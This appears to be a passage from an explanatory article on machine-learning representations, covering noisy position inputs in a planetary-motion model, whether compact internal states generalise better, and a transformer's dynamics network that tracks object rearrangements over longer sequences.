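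The shorter context also made predictions worse. Two exact positions are enough to estimate the velocity, but Liu and colleagues added noise to the past positions during training to make the models more robust. At the noise level that worked best in one of their tests, estimating velocity from two positions would give an error of about 0.7 in each component, when typical speeds were around 1. A model can average out the noise by using more positions, so the older positions contain useful information under these conditions.

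Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would generalize better to unfamiliar situations. One could test this by changing the strength of gravity or adding a second planet, then comparing the two models.

### Do compact states generalise better?

The taxi results fit the idea that compact states generalise better, since the two models with the lowest effective ranks handled detours best. But sequence compression doesn't follow this pattern. Ordinary and multi-token training had almost the same compression score, yet differed by ten percentage points on detours. Joint multi-token prediction had half their compression score but handled detours slightly better than ordinary training. Each objective also changed what the model learned about the future, so any advantage could come from that rather than from compactness.

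The evidence is stronger for recurrent networks. In van Rossem and Saxe's parity experiment, the network gave correct answers on longer strings only after enough states had merged. In a transformer, merging the final vectors doesn't by itself give the model a way to handle longer inputs, because later positions don't take those vectors as input.

One of Teoh and colleagues' experiments separates the role of the vectors from that of the procedure that computes them. They trained a two-layer transformer with Next-Latent Prediction to track rearrangements of five objects over 12 steps, but it failed when tested on 36. The dynamics network had fewer than half as many parameters and had learned only to predict the transformer's next vector. When they ran it on its own, using the transformer only to produce the first vector, it tracked the objects over 36 steps with more than 95% accuracy. Both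 networks had learned from the same vectors, but only the dynamics network computed each new state from the previous one.
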